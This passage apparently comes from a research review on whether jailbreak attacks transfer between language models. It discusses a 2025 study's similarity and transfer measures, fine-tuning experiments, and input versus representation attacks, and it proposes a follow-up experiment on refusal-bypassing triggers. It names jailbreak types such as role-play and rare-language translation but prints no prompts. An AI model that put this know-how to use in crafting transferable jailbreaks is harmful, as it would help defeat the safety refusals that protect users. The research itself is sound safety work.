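Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether similar models are vulnerable to the same attacks. They gave 20 open models, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, 10,329 prompts that combined 33 types of jailbreak with 313 harmful requests. They measured how similar each pair of models was by how many of the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts the two models shared. To measure transfer, they calculated the probability that a jailbreak that worked on the second model had been stronger on the first model than a jailbreak that failed on the second.

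Transfer scores were never low between very similar models, but ranged from low to high between less similar ones. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues' results are compatible with the failures Meade and colleagues found, because Angell and colleagues' transfer score depends only on how the jailbreaks rank by strength. If a strict model resists all but ten prompts, and those ten are the strongest on a lenient model, the score is perfect even though almost every attack fails on the strict model. Angell and colleagues also averaged the two directions of transfer, which hides any difference between them. Their results are therefore consistent with models that share much of their geometry but differ in how readily they refuse.

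They also took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair on the other's answers to harmless instructions, mixed with its own refusals of harmful ones. The models became more similar, and jailbreaks from the retrained model transferred better to the one it imitated. This is the best evidence that similarity helps cause transfer, because the training included none of the other model's responses to harmful requests. But training a model to imitate another's answers can change more than the arrangement of its hidden states. Agreement about neighbours also doesn't show that either model uses class means. Many of the 33 jailbreak types, such as role-play and translation into rarer languages, have readable content that could work on two models simply because both understand it.

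Transfer is only an indirect test of shared geometry. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its internal representations. Input attacks tended to transfer, while representation attacks generally did so only between models with closely aligned geometry. A trigger is an input attack, so it may transfer between models whose class means are arranged differently. If a trigger fails to transfer, the cause could be the tokeniser, the weight the model gives the trigger, or the position of the decision boundary.

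The inconsistent results count against the simple prediction that a string near a centre in one model will work on any model with a similar centre. We can't tell from them whether models share these centres. The newest models tested date from 2024, and if larger models do converge, triggers could transfer more consistently between current ones.

To separate the effect of shared prototypes from that of a shared direction, researchers could fit a linear map between two models' hidden states using ordinary requests, then compare triggers that push requests equally far from refusal in the source model. Triggers that bring requests closer to the mapped class mean should transfer more often if shared prototypes matter, but this closeness should make no difference if only a shared direction matters.
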